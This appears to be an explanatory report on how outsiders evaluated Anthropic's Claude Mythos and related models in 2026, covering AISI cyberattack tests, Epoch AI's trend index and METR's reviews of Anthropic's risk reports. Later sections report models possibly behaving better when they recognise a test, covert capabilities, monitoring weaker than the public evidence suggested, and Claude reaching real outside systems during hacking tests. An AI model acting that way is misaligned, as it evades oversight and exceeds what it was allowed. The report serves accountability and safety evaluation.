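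In May AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and writes that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". But according to Epoch AI, Glasswing members had been using this stronger version since April 7, and the weaker one was an early internal checkpoint. AISI's first results therefore seem to describe a model that the partners never received. The same thing happened with ARC Prize's early test of o3, except that in AISI's case the mismatch made the product look worse.

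Ten attempts are too few to show how much the versions differed on The Last Ones. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least as wide as three against six would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

### How Epoch AI arrived at seven months

Epoch AI's review, published in June, used only public evidence. To find out whether Mythos Preview was unusual for its date, it combined many benchmark scores into one index:

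1. It collected scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Some came from public leaderboards and others from the developers' own documents, and for AISI's tests it had to read values off published charts.
2. It adjusted for tasks that nobody can do. One benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60–70% of them permit the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a full score.
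3. It put the models on a single scale. Benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, so a model that has missed some tests can still be placed by the ones it took.
4. It drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and measured how far Mythos Preview lay above it.

Epoch AI used a modified version of its general index. Indexes of this kind usually give each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, then choose the values that best fit

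expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

so that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The model's lead in months is its gap above the line divided by the line's monthly rise. If the line rises two points a month and reaches 130 in April 2026, a model that scores 144 that month is 14 points above it. The line will not reach 144 until November, so the model is seven months ahead. If the line had been rising one point a month, the same 14 points would put the model 14 months ahead. The answer depends on how fast earlier models improved and where the line starts.

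Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview estimate is good evidence of a jump, but the size of the jump is much less certain than "seven months" suggests.

The index also has the weaknesses of its data. Much of the lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark that Anthropic built. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw it tried on that benchmark. ExploitBench has published full runs for the other models but only averages for the version of Mythos Preview that partners received. Of these four sources, only AISI's results come from a government body running the model itself.

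Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks their argument was reasonable at the time. They were often looking at scores for the early checkpoint, and scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to distinguish a better model. Newer benchmarks, where scores were further from the maximum, separated the two.

Another objection is that a larger model ought to be better. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos is no break in the trend given its size and the time elapsed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break. This fits Epoch AI's result, since the index measures how early an ability arrived, not why. The trend may also have been getting steeper. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking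 ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster estimate.

### More flaws found, or more people looking?

The other half of Anthropic's claim, finding flaws, is harder to judge. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for it that was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

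Organizations with access also praised the model. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division said the model beat earlier ones and had suggested further improvements to some of the division's best-tested code. These organizations know their own software, but Anthropic had given them free use of the model, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

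The number of flaws found and the praise could both result from a bigger search rather than a better model. Up to $100 million in credits paid for a very large search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISI's tests support this suspicion. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that results in those tests kept improving as AISI spent more.

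The least flattering account concerns curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that the older tools had already caught whatever Mythos Preview could have caught. That may be right for curl, but curl has so few flaws left that it is a poor test of how many more a better model would find elsewhere.

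The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it if the tester has already picked out the right piece of code.

There is a little evidence of a real gain. On a private Anthropic benchmark in which models look for flaws and then try to exploit them, Mythos Preview made the software crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Outsiders can't inspect that benchmark, and its scores don't separate finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious, which could still save security teams a great deal of work. To settle the question, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws.

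### Publicity or precaution

A company that says its product is too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and nobody can show that the product is worse than advertised. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic had not made clear "what role humans played" in finding the flaws, and suspected hype. After publishing a video that some people found too alarming, Wiblin was "50/50" on the question posed in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

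The security case does not depend on trusting Anthropic's motives. AISI watched the model take over a simulated company network, and many real companies have weak defences, so giving defenders a head start is sensible. Epoch AI concluded that after a wide release, everyone would probably have had to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 had come out without a catastrophe, but by Epoch AI's measure GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at exploiting flaws than the version Anthropic had held back.

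Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay of Mythos among the safety measures that had cost the company commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the listed measures were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations had left Anthropic no real choice. The restriction could have been both a precaution and a source of publicity. It was justified on the evidence, but it also made the least certain part of the April claim, the leap in the model's ability to find flaws, almost impossible for outsiders to test.

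### What Fable 5 opened to testing

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. According to mythos.one, a personal website that collects Anthropic's statements, Fable 5 redirects high-risk requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 runs without such safeguards in some fields.

Outsiders could now try a model of this class on ordinary work, and they used it for Pokémon games, research problems and long file reviews. They could also test the safeguards by checking whether dangerous requests got through and whether harmless security work got blocked. They still could not measure the model's hacking ability, because a hacking test on Fable 5 might measure Opus 4.8 instead. On a benchmark by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. A low score from Fable 5 would therefore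 suggest that the safeguard worked, but would be weak evidence of the underlying model's ability.

Developers avoid this problem by switching the safeguards off for such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Few outsiders can do the same. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. More people can therefore check the claims than in April, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

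### METR's review of a claim about safety

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Part of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. A test that misses an ability helps a developer argue that the model lacks it. Models may also recognize a test and behave better than usual during it, which the report lists as a limitation.

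METR, the research group that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also used written answers and interviews with Anthropic staff.

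Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Agreement based on limited abilities does not apply to later models, which may have the abilities that July's models lacked.

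The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

Anthropic also had the right to redact or block the review. It did neither, and METR says that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. Still, a company's right to block reviews makes the published ones a little like published demonstrations, because readers don't know how many others the company stopped. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since in May METR (2026) published a review which found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Better terms are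 also possible, as in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where none of the four participating companies had the right to approve the public report.

### More access and more redactions

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

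METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much redactions matter. The table draws on Jurkovic and colleagues, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal report, scores of unreleased models, training metrics and staff interviews |
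| Tests METR ran on unreleased models for it | None | None |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned far more the second time but could show readers less of what it learned. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That reason is plausible, but it could also be used to justify redacting almost anything embarrassing. METR was at least able to disclose where redactions affected its conclusions. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

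The access corrected one public impression. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

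A month before the new terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses a narrower test of independence, focused on shares in the company and on financial or operational dependence. METR called a report "far from adequate" while Anthropic held a veto, which counts against the idea that friendship has silenced it. Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

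An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates can still lead that company to examine its own records more closely. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got into real outside systems during hacking tests, and had found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

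Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but METR had to weigh evidence that even Anthropic's researchers interpreted differently. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is also discussing an evaluator's role with Anthropic, said repeatable tests matter as well as access. AISI has such a test, The Last Ones, which it could run again when a newer Mythos arrived. Another group could repeat METR's November assessment only if Anthropic showed it the same records.
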